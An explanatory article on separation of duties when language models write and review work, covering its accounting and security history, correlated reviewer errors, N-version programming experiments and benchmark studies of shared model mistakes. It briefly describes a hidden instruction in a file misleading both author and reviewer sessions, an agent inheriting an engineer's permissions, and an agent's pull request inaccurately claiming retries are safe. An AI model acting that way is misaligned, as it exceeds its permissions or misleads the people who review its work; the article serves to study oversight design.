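# Separation of duties in AI-assisted work: independent models, separate roles and accountable people

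## What separation of duties is and what changes when a model does the work

Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or system may both carry out a consequential task and approve it. For example, a clerk who enters a payment into a company's banking system may not release it; a second employee must review and release it. The rule is part of what accountants call internal control, the procedures an organization uses to protect its money and records from fraud and mistakes. US federal agencies also work under this rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *Federal Internal Control Standards* for these agencies list segregation of duties, another name for the same rule, among the control activities that managers design.

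Language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text, now write software, draft reports and recommend decisions. A second model can check the result within minutes, but it catches little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Shared mistakes are harder to rule out with models than they were with clerks.

The *author* is the model, or the person using a model, that produces the work. The *reviewer* is the model or person that looks for defects in it, and the *approver* is the person or system whose consent lets the work take effect. The same party often reviews and approves the work. Under separation of duties, the author may not also be the approver.

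### The rule before AI

*Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook on computer security (2020), begins the history in the warehouses of the ancient Middle East, where a keeper sealed tokens for a farmer's stored goods in a clay envelope and later broke the seal in front of a witness. Medieval firms that outgrew the owner's family had to hire outside managers, and they controlled the risk of fraud with double-entry bookkeeping. Each transaction goes into two books, as a credit in one and a debit in the other, and the books must balance at the end of the day. In all but the smallest firms, a different clerk kept each book, so most frauds needed two people.

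There are two ways to split a task. Under dual control, two people authorize the same act together, as when two bank managers must both sign a letter of guarantee. Under functional separation, different people do complementary parts of a process. For example, one clerk raises a purchase order, a storekeeper records that the goods arrived, an accounts clerk compares both with the invoice, and a manager signs the check. Anderson thinks functional separation is often more important, because it divides know-how as well as access.

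Computer scientists adopted the idea in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure systems. The fifth, "separation of privilege", is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key (page reprinted in Levchenko, 2017, *CSE 127*). Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to R. Needham in 1973. Once the lock is shut, different programs, organizations or individuals can each hold a key, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. Their examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. Another of the eight principles, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires.

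In 1987, Dave Clark, a computer scientist, and Dave Wilson, an accountant, turned banking practice into a formal model. It concerns the integrity of records, for which secrecy matters little. As Anderson describes the model, protected data such as account balances can change only through approved procedures, each of which must keep the books in balance and add an entry to a permanent log. Each permission is a triple that names a person, a procedure and the data that person may run it on. A bank can give the clerk the triple for entering payments and the manager the triple for releasing them, and ensure that nobody holds both. The paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But the model requires only an "appropriate"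 separation of duties, without defining what is appropriate. It also misses many simple errors, such as a payment into the wrong customer's account, because the books still balance.

A more administrative version is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog that NIST last revised in full in 2020 and amended in August 2025. AC-5 requires an organization to decide and document for itself which duties need separating, then set its system permissions to match. The control is meant to address abuse of authorized privileges and reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". For example, NIST says the staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit of them. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state policy based on the catalog, gives development and testing as examples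 of functions that different people should perform. A model that writes both a program and its tests performs both functions.

Separation of duties has mainly targeted a single dishonest insider. Saltzer and Schroeder also listed accidents, but protection against error was mostly a by-product of having a second person look at the work before signing.

### Two sessions, one set of weights

The rule works on people because corrupting two of them is hard. A dishonest clerk has to find a manager willing to join in, trust him with the plan and share the money. The rule protects less well against honest mistakes, but the manager has his own training and memory, and he hasn't already convinced himself that the invoice is genuine. The classic statements of the rule mostly take this independence for granted. They count keys, people or roles, which was a fair proxy for independence when people did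 the work.

A model's output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers set during training. A company can use one session of a model to write code and another to review it, and give each session its own account, permissions and name in the log. The access system then registers two parties, which satisfies the formal rule, but both sessions run on the same weights. If those weights lead the author to overlook a danger, they may well lead the reviewer to overlook it too, without any collusion. These are *correlated errors*, which two models, or an author and a reviewer, make on the same items more often than chance would produce. *Self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere, is a separate concern that could make a reviewer lenient even about a defect it can detect.

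A second session of the same model can still catch a problem the first missed, either because it has a new instruction or because models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs on the same input can differ. Human pairs are not fully independent either, since two accountants from one firm may use the same checklist and share its gaps. How much a second session adds has to be measured. The formal rule doesn't help with this, because an access system treats two sessions of one model the same as two unrelated models.

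Anderson describes a close precedent in payment fraud, where criminals take over two employees' accounts to get money out of a firm. Infecting two clerks' PCs is easier than corrupting two clerks, and it may not be hard at all if the firm configures all its PCs the same way. A system administrator might not need to infect any PCs, since he could create two fictitious users who together authorize a large payment. For models, the counterpart of the infection is a malicious instruction hidden in a file. If it can mislead the session that writes the code, it has a good chance of misleading an identical reviewer that opens the same file.

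Agents add a problem of identity. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and using other software, and it may use the login of the person who started it. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants authorizations a "principal", and define it as the unit of accountability. A principal that several individuals use is a "protection group". An engineer's login becomes something like a protection group when an agent works under it, because the log then has one name for two actors. The agent can also do whatever the engineer is permitted to do. In an incident at Amazon, an agent inherited an engineer's permissions.

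Existing controls cover part of this. NIST applies least privilege to users and to processes acting on their behalf. It also has an optional control that prevents selected software from running with higher privileges than the person running it. An agent with exactly its user's permissions satisfies the optional control, but it may still be able to write and release a change if the user could do both. Strict least privilege would, in practice, require giving the agent its own account with no right to approve anything.

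### Five separations in one change to a payment service

Suppose a company runs a service that sends its customers' payments to a bank. Sometimes the bank's reply fails to arrive and the service reports an error, so an engineer asks an agent to make the service try again. The agent writes the code and opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to a code base that is held for review before anyone merges it.

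To prevent double payments, the bank requires a key with every request and pays only once if two requests carry the same key. The service should therefore create one key per payment and reuse it on each retry, but the agent's code creates a new key for each attempt. If the bank pays and its reply gets lost, the service sends the payment again under a new key, and the customer pays twice. The agent also wrote tests, but their simulated bank either pays and confirms or refuses. The tests all pass because they never cover a lost reply. In the pull request description, the agent wrote that retries are safe because every request has a unique key.

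A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of real defects it flags, and its *miss rate* is the share it overlooks. A *false alarm* is a report of a defect that does not exist. A reviewer that objected to every line would never miss the double payment, but it would raise so many false alarms that the engineer would soon stop reading its reports.

A company can separate author from reviewer by model lineage, role, context and prompt, evidence, or authority to approve, and it can have any one of these separations without the others.

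A model's *lineage* is its base model, its training data and any model whose outputs were used to train it. Using a different lineage here means giving the retry code to a model that hopefully did not learn the same confusion between a unique key and a repeated one. A *model family* is the series that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude, GPT or Qwen. Family is only a rough guide to lineage, because a developer may train its model on the outputs of a rival's, which makes the two families related. NIST has a stricter idea of independence for the filters that inspect data passing between networks of different security levels. It counts a second filter as independent if it has a different code base and different supporting libraries, as when two image filters use different vendors' libraries. A model's closest equivalent to a supporting library is its training data, which customers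 usually cannot inspect.

*Role* is the job each party is given. The author's job was to make retries work. The reviewer could have an adversarial role, such as finding a sequence of events in which a customer pays twice, which is more specific than judging whether the code looks correct. Having two models both judge whether the code looks correct is dual control. Under functional separation, one model would write the change, another would attack it, and somebody outside the team would compare the service's records with the bank's each evening. Roles can also change during the work, because a reviewer that rewrites a faulty line becomes the author of the new one, which then needs another reviewer.

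A model's *context* is the text it has before it, and its *prompt* is the instruction it works from. *Fresh-context review* takes place in a new session that cannot see the conversation in which the work was made. The reviewer of the retry code then starts without the author's reasoning about unique keys, unless it reads that reasoning in the pull-request description. The reviewer can also miss facts it needs. If the engineer mentioned in the original conversation that the bank discards its keys after a day, a fresh reviewer will not know this and may approve code that retries on the second day and makes the payment again. Whoever writes the reviewer's instruction also decides what the review will cover, as when an agent starts its own reviewer and tells it to check the delay between retries.

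*Evidence* is what the reviewer checks the work against. A model of another lineage, in a fresh session and an adversarial role, may still accept the change if its only evidence is the author's simulated bank. Better evidence would be the bank's own documentation, a test that someone else wrote, or a replay of real cases in which the reply went missing. Auditors have repeatedly had to learn the need for independent evidence. In 2020, about €2.1 billion that the German payments firm Wirecard had claimed to hold in the Philippines turned out to be missing. Wirecard's auditor, EY, was a separate firm with a separate role, but Anderson writes that for three years it had relied on screenshots from Wirecard and had not checked the statements with the banks. The *evidence trail* is the set of tests, sources, logs and signatures from which a third party can check both the work and the review. It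 is more useful when someone other than the author produced part of it.

*Authority to approve* decides whether the review has any effect. A reviewer may describe the double payment exactly, but if the engineer can merge the change anyway, the review is only advice. Separation here means that neither the agent nor any login it can reach can merge the pull request. Approval also matters more than it once did. Banks traditionally had separate teams write, test and run code, and Anderson notes that as firms combine development with operations, they rely more on source code review. How much approval a change needs depends on how soon someone would notice a fault and whether the company could undo it. A duplicate payment shows up at the next comparison with the bank's records, and the company can refund it. When a fault is discovered late and the money is hard to recover, as with a corrupt bank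 guarantee, the effort has to go into prevention.

That authority must belong to a *named decision-maker*, an identified person who has the power to refuse the work and answers for letting it through. For the retry code, this might be the engineer in charge of payments, looking at a row of passed tests and a favorable report from a second model. She is then at risk of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should have made them doubt it. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that a person must follow before gaining access to something, and said that it introduces "an opportunity for human judgment". A required approval gives the engineer that opportunity, but she can still approve the code without opening it.

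## Theory: the chance that two reviewers miss the same defect

A second reviewer adds value by catching defects that the first one missed, and its overall catch rate can be a poor guide to how many of those it will catch. Suppose two reviewers check every change to the payment service separately, and an objection from either stops the change. Each misses a share p of the defects. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is p². If not, that share also depends on the correlation between their misses, φ (phi), which is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for reviewers that always miss the same defects.

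To see how φ enters, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. A reviewer's score then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). By definition, φ is the share of defects that both miss, minus p², divided by p(1 − p). Solving for the share that both miss gives

p² + φp(1 − p).

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mathematical paper on groups of AI agents that pool their answers, offers a way to picture this. The two reviewers behave as one with probability φ and independently otherwise. They then both miss a fraction φp + (1 − φ)p² of the defects, which is the same expression.

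Suppose there are 100 defects and two reviewers who each miss 30% of them. If their misses are independent, an average of 9 defects get past both. With φ = 0.5, the average is 9 + 0.5 × 21 = 19.5, because the second reviewer catches 70% of all defects but only 35% of the 30 that the first missed. If both reviewers miss the same defects, 30 get past them, the same as with one reviewer.

A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If the second reviewer misses 60% of defects, independently of the first, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 of every 100, which is slightly fewer than 19.5. A company might therefore do better with a less capable model of a different lineage than with a close relative of the first reviewer. For unequal miss rates p and q, the joint miss rate is pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), so this small advantage disappears once the weaker reviewer's own correlation with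 the first exceeds about 0.07.

The miss rates in the formula should be measured on defects the actual author makes, because a reviewer that shares the author's misconceptions may catch far fewer of these than it would in a general mix of defects.

### Why separate work fails together

Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. The calculated gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently, and many engineers assumed that keeping the teams apart would make the failures independent.

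Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it would not. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. Two programs drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this comes to

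E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise two programs will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their authors never met. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail as well.

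The same reasoning works for review, with defects in place of inputs. Suppose half the defects are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50%. The average miss rate, p, is 30%, so if misses were independent, both reviewers would miss 9% of all defects. Instead, they both miss 1% of the easy defects and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. The variance of the miss rate across defects is 0.04, and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives a correlation, φ, of about 0.19. Two reviewers would have this correlation even if they had nothing in common except finding the same defects hard.

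The error from assuming independence grows when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the other four are rare and each cause between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but in this example they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

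Variation in difficulty also increases the number of versions a system needs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, five voting versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable, it would take 17. On an input where more than half the population fails, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. The same could happen to a panel of reviewers that decides by majority, but not to one where a single objection stops the change.

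Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that work by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. An input now has one difficulty under method A and another under method B, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are hard under A tend to be easy under B, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose reviewer A misses 10% of one half of the defects and 50% of the other half, and reviewer B has the opposite weakness. Together they miss 5% of each half, so 5 defects in 100 get through, compared with 13 when both find the same half hard.

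A negative covariance requires reviewers with different weaknesses, which probably means different ways of working. Keeping reviewers apart cannot produce it. For the retry code, a model that reads the code and a test that withholds the bank's reply plausibly have different weaknesses. Two models that both read the code may miss defects in the same lines, even if the models are unrelated. Predicting whether reviewers share weaknesses is hard. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating the difficulty of even one input would take many independently written programs. Reviews by models are much cheaper to collect than programs by people, so a company could estimate how difficult a planted defect is to find by giving it to many models many times.

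### The Knight and Leveson experiment

By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg. Earlier experiments had found faults shared by such programs, but none was designed to test whether the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

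Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of the same program. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system, and it read radar echoes, checked them against 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

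Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 cases where two or more failed. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

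Using two universities did not prevent this, since programs from both were among those that failed together. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification.

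Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming process casual, thought 200 acceptance tests far too few and considered the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own six-version experiment, which had only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

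In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance stage, and that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause both to fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no test of independence. A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and also rejected it.

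The reply is one side's account, but the NASA result makes it hard to dismiss the 1986 finding as the result of careless students. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process would have produced fewer shared faults, but nobody had run a controlled comparison at the time of the reply.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for the one problem they tested, and their experiment does not prove that a second version is useless. According to their reply, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three that voted, about 17 times lower. However, Littlewood and colleagues note that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Similarly, the pair of reviewers a company chooses may do much better or worse than the average pair.

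Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the acceptance test. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a useful gain but smaller than the one for the students' programs. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If so, even a reviewer from a different developer could repeat the author's misreading when it works from the same document.

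Instead of assuming that reviewers fail independently, a company can measure how often they miss the same defect. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires. Measurement is much easier when each reviewer misses 30% of defects. The company can give both reviewers a few hundred known defects and count how many both miss, which is enough to tell a joint miss rate of 9% from one of 19.5%.

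### Three or more reviewers

The miss rates and φ determine how many defects get past two reviewers, but not how many get past three. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30 defects out of 100, with φ = 0.5 between every pair, so that any two share 19.5 misses on average. In one case, all three miss the same 19.5 defects and each misses another 10.5 alone. In another, all three share only 9 misses, and each pair shares another 10.5 that the third reviewer catches. The miss rates and correlations are the same in both cases, but more than twice as many defects get past all three reviewers in the first.

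Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β for the rate at which all members of a pool fail on the same item, and proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine β for three or more members. In one of Chen's models, all members fail on a fixed share of items and err independently on the rest. Suppose every reviewer misses the same 10 defects in 100, and each misses 30 overall. Two reviewers then both miss 14.4 defects on average, and three all miss 11. However many more such reviewers are added, they can catch at most one more defect, because they all miss the same 10. Reducing the total further requires a reviewer that can detect some of those 10.

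β also limits what a pool can achieve by choosing among its members' answers. A majority vote does this, and so does a router, which picks a model for each question, or a cascade, which turns to a stronger model when a cheap one is unsure. The accuracy of any such rule is at most 1 − β. The proof takes one line, since if every member is wrong, there is no right answer to choose. Chen credits the ceiling to earlier work on combining classifiers. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), a September correction, attributes the β that Chen first measured on a mathematics benchmark to evaluation errors, but the bound doesn't depend on any measurement.

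The ceiling applies to choosing among finished answers, but reviewers often send work back for revision. If three models write the retry code and all three create a new key for each attempt, a vote can only select code that may pay twice. A reviewer who works out what happens when the bank's reply goes missing can return the code with that sequence of events, and the author can then write a fourth version, to which the ceiling doesn't apply. This only requires someone to recognize the fault, which may be easier than writing the correct code from scratch. Even one of the three models that made the mistake might recognize it when given a failing test.

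A similar ceiling does apply to detection. If β now stands for the share of defects that every reviewer misses, no rule that acts only on the reviewers' objections can catch more than 1 − β of the defects, because such a rule never sends back a change that nobody objected to. Raising that ceiling takes either evidence that none of the reviewers had or another reviewer with different blind spots. When work is sent back, the revision may contain a new defect, or a mistaken objection may lead the author to break correct code. The final result can therefore be better or worse than 1 − β.

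### The cost in false alarms

If one objection is enough to stop a change, adding a reviewer doesn't let more defects through, but each reviewer also raises false alarms. Suppose each reviewer objects to 10% of the 900 sound changes, and that both false alarms and misses are independent between reviewers.

| Reviewers | Defective changes stopped, of 100 | Sound changes stopped, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
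| 1 | 70 | 90 |
| 2 | 91 | 171 |
| 3 | 97 | 244 |

The second reviewer stops 21 more defective changes and 81 more sound ones, or about four false alarms for each extra defect caught. The third raises nearly twelve false alarms for each extra defect caught, and someone has to look into every objection that either reviewer adds.

Correlation reduces both numbers. If φ is 0.5 for misses and for false alarms, the second reviewer adds only 10.5 catches and 40.5 false alarms. Each extra catch still comes with about four false alarms, but the company pays for a full second review and gets half the extra catches that an independent reviewer would add. It could instead stop a change only when both reviewers object. With independent reviewers, this rule would reduce the number of sound changes stopped to 9 but let 51 defects through, compared with 30 for a single reviewer.

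*The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) examines the same trade-off for candidate AI models that must pass a set of tests before release. Each additional required pass makes a clearance more trustworthy but rejects more good candidates. In the configuration studied, a candidate has to pass eight tests to reach the target level of trust if the tests are independent. If the correlation between the underlying scores is 0.5, it has to pass 5,182, and fewer than one good candidate in ten survives. The calculation assumes that all tests have the same error rates and that every pair is equally correlated, so the exact figure means little for any real set of tests. Requiring every reviewer to approve a pull request is the same kind of rule. The paper recommends setting the required level of trust first and then choosing the most lenient rule that reaches it, because that rule keeps the most good candidates.

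## Benchmark measurements: how often different models make the same mistakes

The theory does not determine how large φ, the correlation between two reviewers' misses, is for real models. Most of the available data comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Hundreds of models have answered the same questions, so anyone can check which questions two models both get wrong. Two models that fail on the same questions probably have some of the same gaps, although answering a question is a different task from reviewing someone's work.

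In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers from two public leaderboards. The one from the model-hosting site Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

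Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the average pair still picked the same wrong option 42.3% of the time.

However, two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. An examiner may include an option that results from a common slip, and two models with nothing else in common could both pick it, much as Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes.

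The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 2.4%. If their errors are correlated with φ = 0.5, both are wrong on 12% and give the same wrong answer on 7.2%. The match rate is 60% in both cases, but the models are both wrong three times as often in the second.

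Kim and colleagues also looked at which pairs of models match most often. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which they could identify only on Hugging Face, added 7.6 points. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added about 5.5 points, and more if the other model was also accurate. A company that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes, even if they come from different developers.

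In a third dataset, which had no answer options, 20 models rated how well resumes fit job descriptions. Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with their own for 450 resume-job pairs. Different models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. But fit is a matter of opinion, and any quirk in the human ratings would look like an error that all 20 models share.

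### A similarity measure that corrects for accuracy

Two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree, even if they have nothing else in common. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, for a total overlap of 82%. If each is right on only half the questions, the overlap is 50%. An older measure, error consistency, subtracts this chance overlap, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

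Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted it into a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Two models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between two options therefore count as similar, although their top choices differ. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has k options, then

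chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their expected chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. The first term is agreement on the right answer, and the second is agreement on the same wrong answer. If the models actually agree 75% of the time, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.28. It would be 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree.

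Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. CAPA assumes that independent models fail on a random subset of questions, so some similarity would appear just because some questions are hard for every model, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. But similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

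In another test, closer to review, nine models judged written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If they were about as accurate in their written answers, the judge accepted at least half of the small Qwen model's wrong answers and at least about a third of the Llama model's.

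These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say that to establish a cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. The Qwen example suggests that a judge from another family can still accept a large share of wrong answers.

### The question that all 67 models failed

In Chen's 1 − β ceiling, β is how often every model in a pool fails the same question, which pairwise comparisons can't show. Chen measured β in June 2026 with 67 models from 21 providers, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to small open models. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that require a written answer. β was therefore 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%.

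Chen found similar rates on harder mathematics and competitive programming, but no such failures on multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, all the models failed the same ten. The June paper concluded that shared failure depends on whether a task is open-ended, whatever its subject. That would have implied that models reviewing code were also prone to shared failures, because code review is open-ended.

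In September, Chen withdrew these results in an update to *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win*. An audit had found evaluation errors in all 17 MATH-500 questions. One had a truncated answer, and the other 16 had grading defects. For example, the answer key listed "x=5" and "864 inches²" in a form no response could match, so the grading program rejected correct answers from all 67 models.

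| Benchmark | Questions every model failed, June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competitive programming (18 models) | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond, options removed | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Most of the ten science questions could not be answered without their answer options, and Chen's raters judged the one remaining MMLU-Pro question ambiguous. The science result depends somewhat on the marking, because every model still fails four of the 54 questions if all five AI judges must accept an answer. The best model's score on the MATH-500 questions rose from 83.6% in June to 98.8%.

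The correction removes Chen's evidence that current models share blind spots on open-ended tasks, and with it the claim that sharing them depends on the question's format. It also removes the main real-world example of pairwise correlations understating β. Chen's mathematical results, including the ceiling, still hold.

Zero failures in 330 questions is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. A pool of 67 fails only when every member is wrong, whereas a company with two reviewers is exposed whenever both are wrong, which can happen far more often.

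Chen now thinks the main obstacle to combining models is knowing which one to trust on a given question. In the June experiments, four programs that tried to pick the best model for each question did almost no better than always using the single best one. Review is easier in this respect because a reviewer can give a reason for its objection, and someone can check that reason without first deciding which model is more reliable.

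### When the answer key is wrong

Chen's mistake also matters for the pairwise studies. Stanford AI Lab reports that as many as 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, are flawed. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5 questions in 100, and two good models answer all five correctly. Both are marked wrong on all five, and they give the same "wrong" answer each time. These five make up a third of each model's apparent errors if each has 15, but the key accounts for at most a tenth if each has 50. Faulty keys would therefore make accurate models look more alike than weak ones, and may explain part of the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found.

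The same problem affects *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which studies whether agreement is a sign of correctness. In the main part, 53 graduate students put questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For 28% of the questions, every student who asked gpt-4.1 got a consistent wrong answer.

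The students wrote their own prompts, so these errors often recurred even when both the session and the instruction were new. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, notes that the records pool different prompts and don't identify the model versions, which makes it hard to tell what caused the variation that did occur. Asking one model repeatedly is also a poor way to catch errors it makes consistently. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Tan and colleagues showed that detectors that look for inconsistency do worse than chance on such errors.

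Ding then compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 of the questions. The baseline was stricter than random guessing because it accounted for each model's tendency to choose some option letters more than others.

| Claude model | Questions both it and gpt-4.1 got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
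| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. In these shared errors, both providers' models mostly repeated the same wrong answer across runs, so a company that treats confident agreement between two brands as proof would have accepted those answers. But Ding calls the comparison exploratory, and about a dozen questions per pair is very little data. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. On one of these, the answer key gave B and every model answered D. This could be a shared misconception or a mistake in the key, and someone who knows the subject would have to read the question to find out.

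### What a brand name says about lineage

A company looking for an independent reviewer usually has only the brand to judge by. Chen's June paper gives some idea of how much changing brands reduces shared errors. It reports the correlation φ for wrong answers rather than missed defects. The correlation was 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy.

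In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss 30 defects in 100. If φ were 0.80, about 26 defects would get past both, so a second session of the same model would catch only about four that the first had missed. With a different model and a φ of 0.42, about 18 would get past both, and the second reviewer would catch about 12.

Most of the measured benefit comes from using a different model at all, and choosing one from another family adds less. Among 15 models, pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.40 on MMLU-Pro, and pairs from different families 0.38. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the figures were 0.53 and 0.46. In the same example, choosing the second model from another family would catch 0.5 to 1.5 more defects per 100.

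All of these correlations use the June grading. A grading fault raises the correlation for every pair, so the differences between correlations are probably more reliable than their absolute values. Only nine of the 105 pairs were of models from the same family.

Models with different names may also be connected. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. One may derive from the other, but a recording error on the leaderboard would produce the same pattern.

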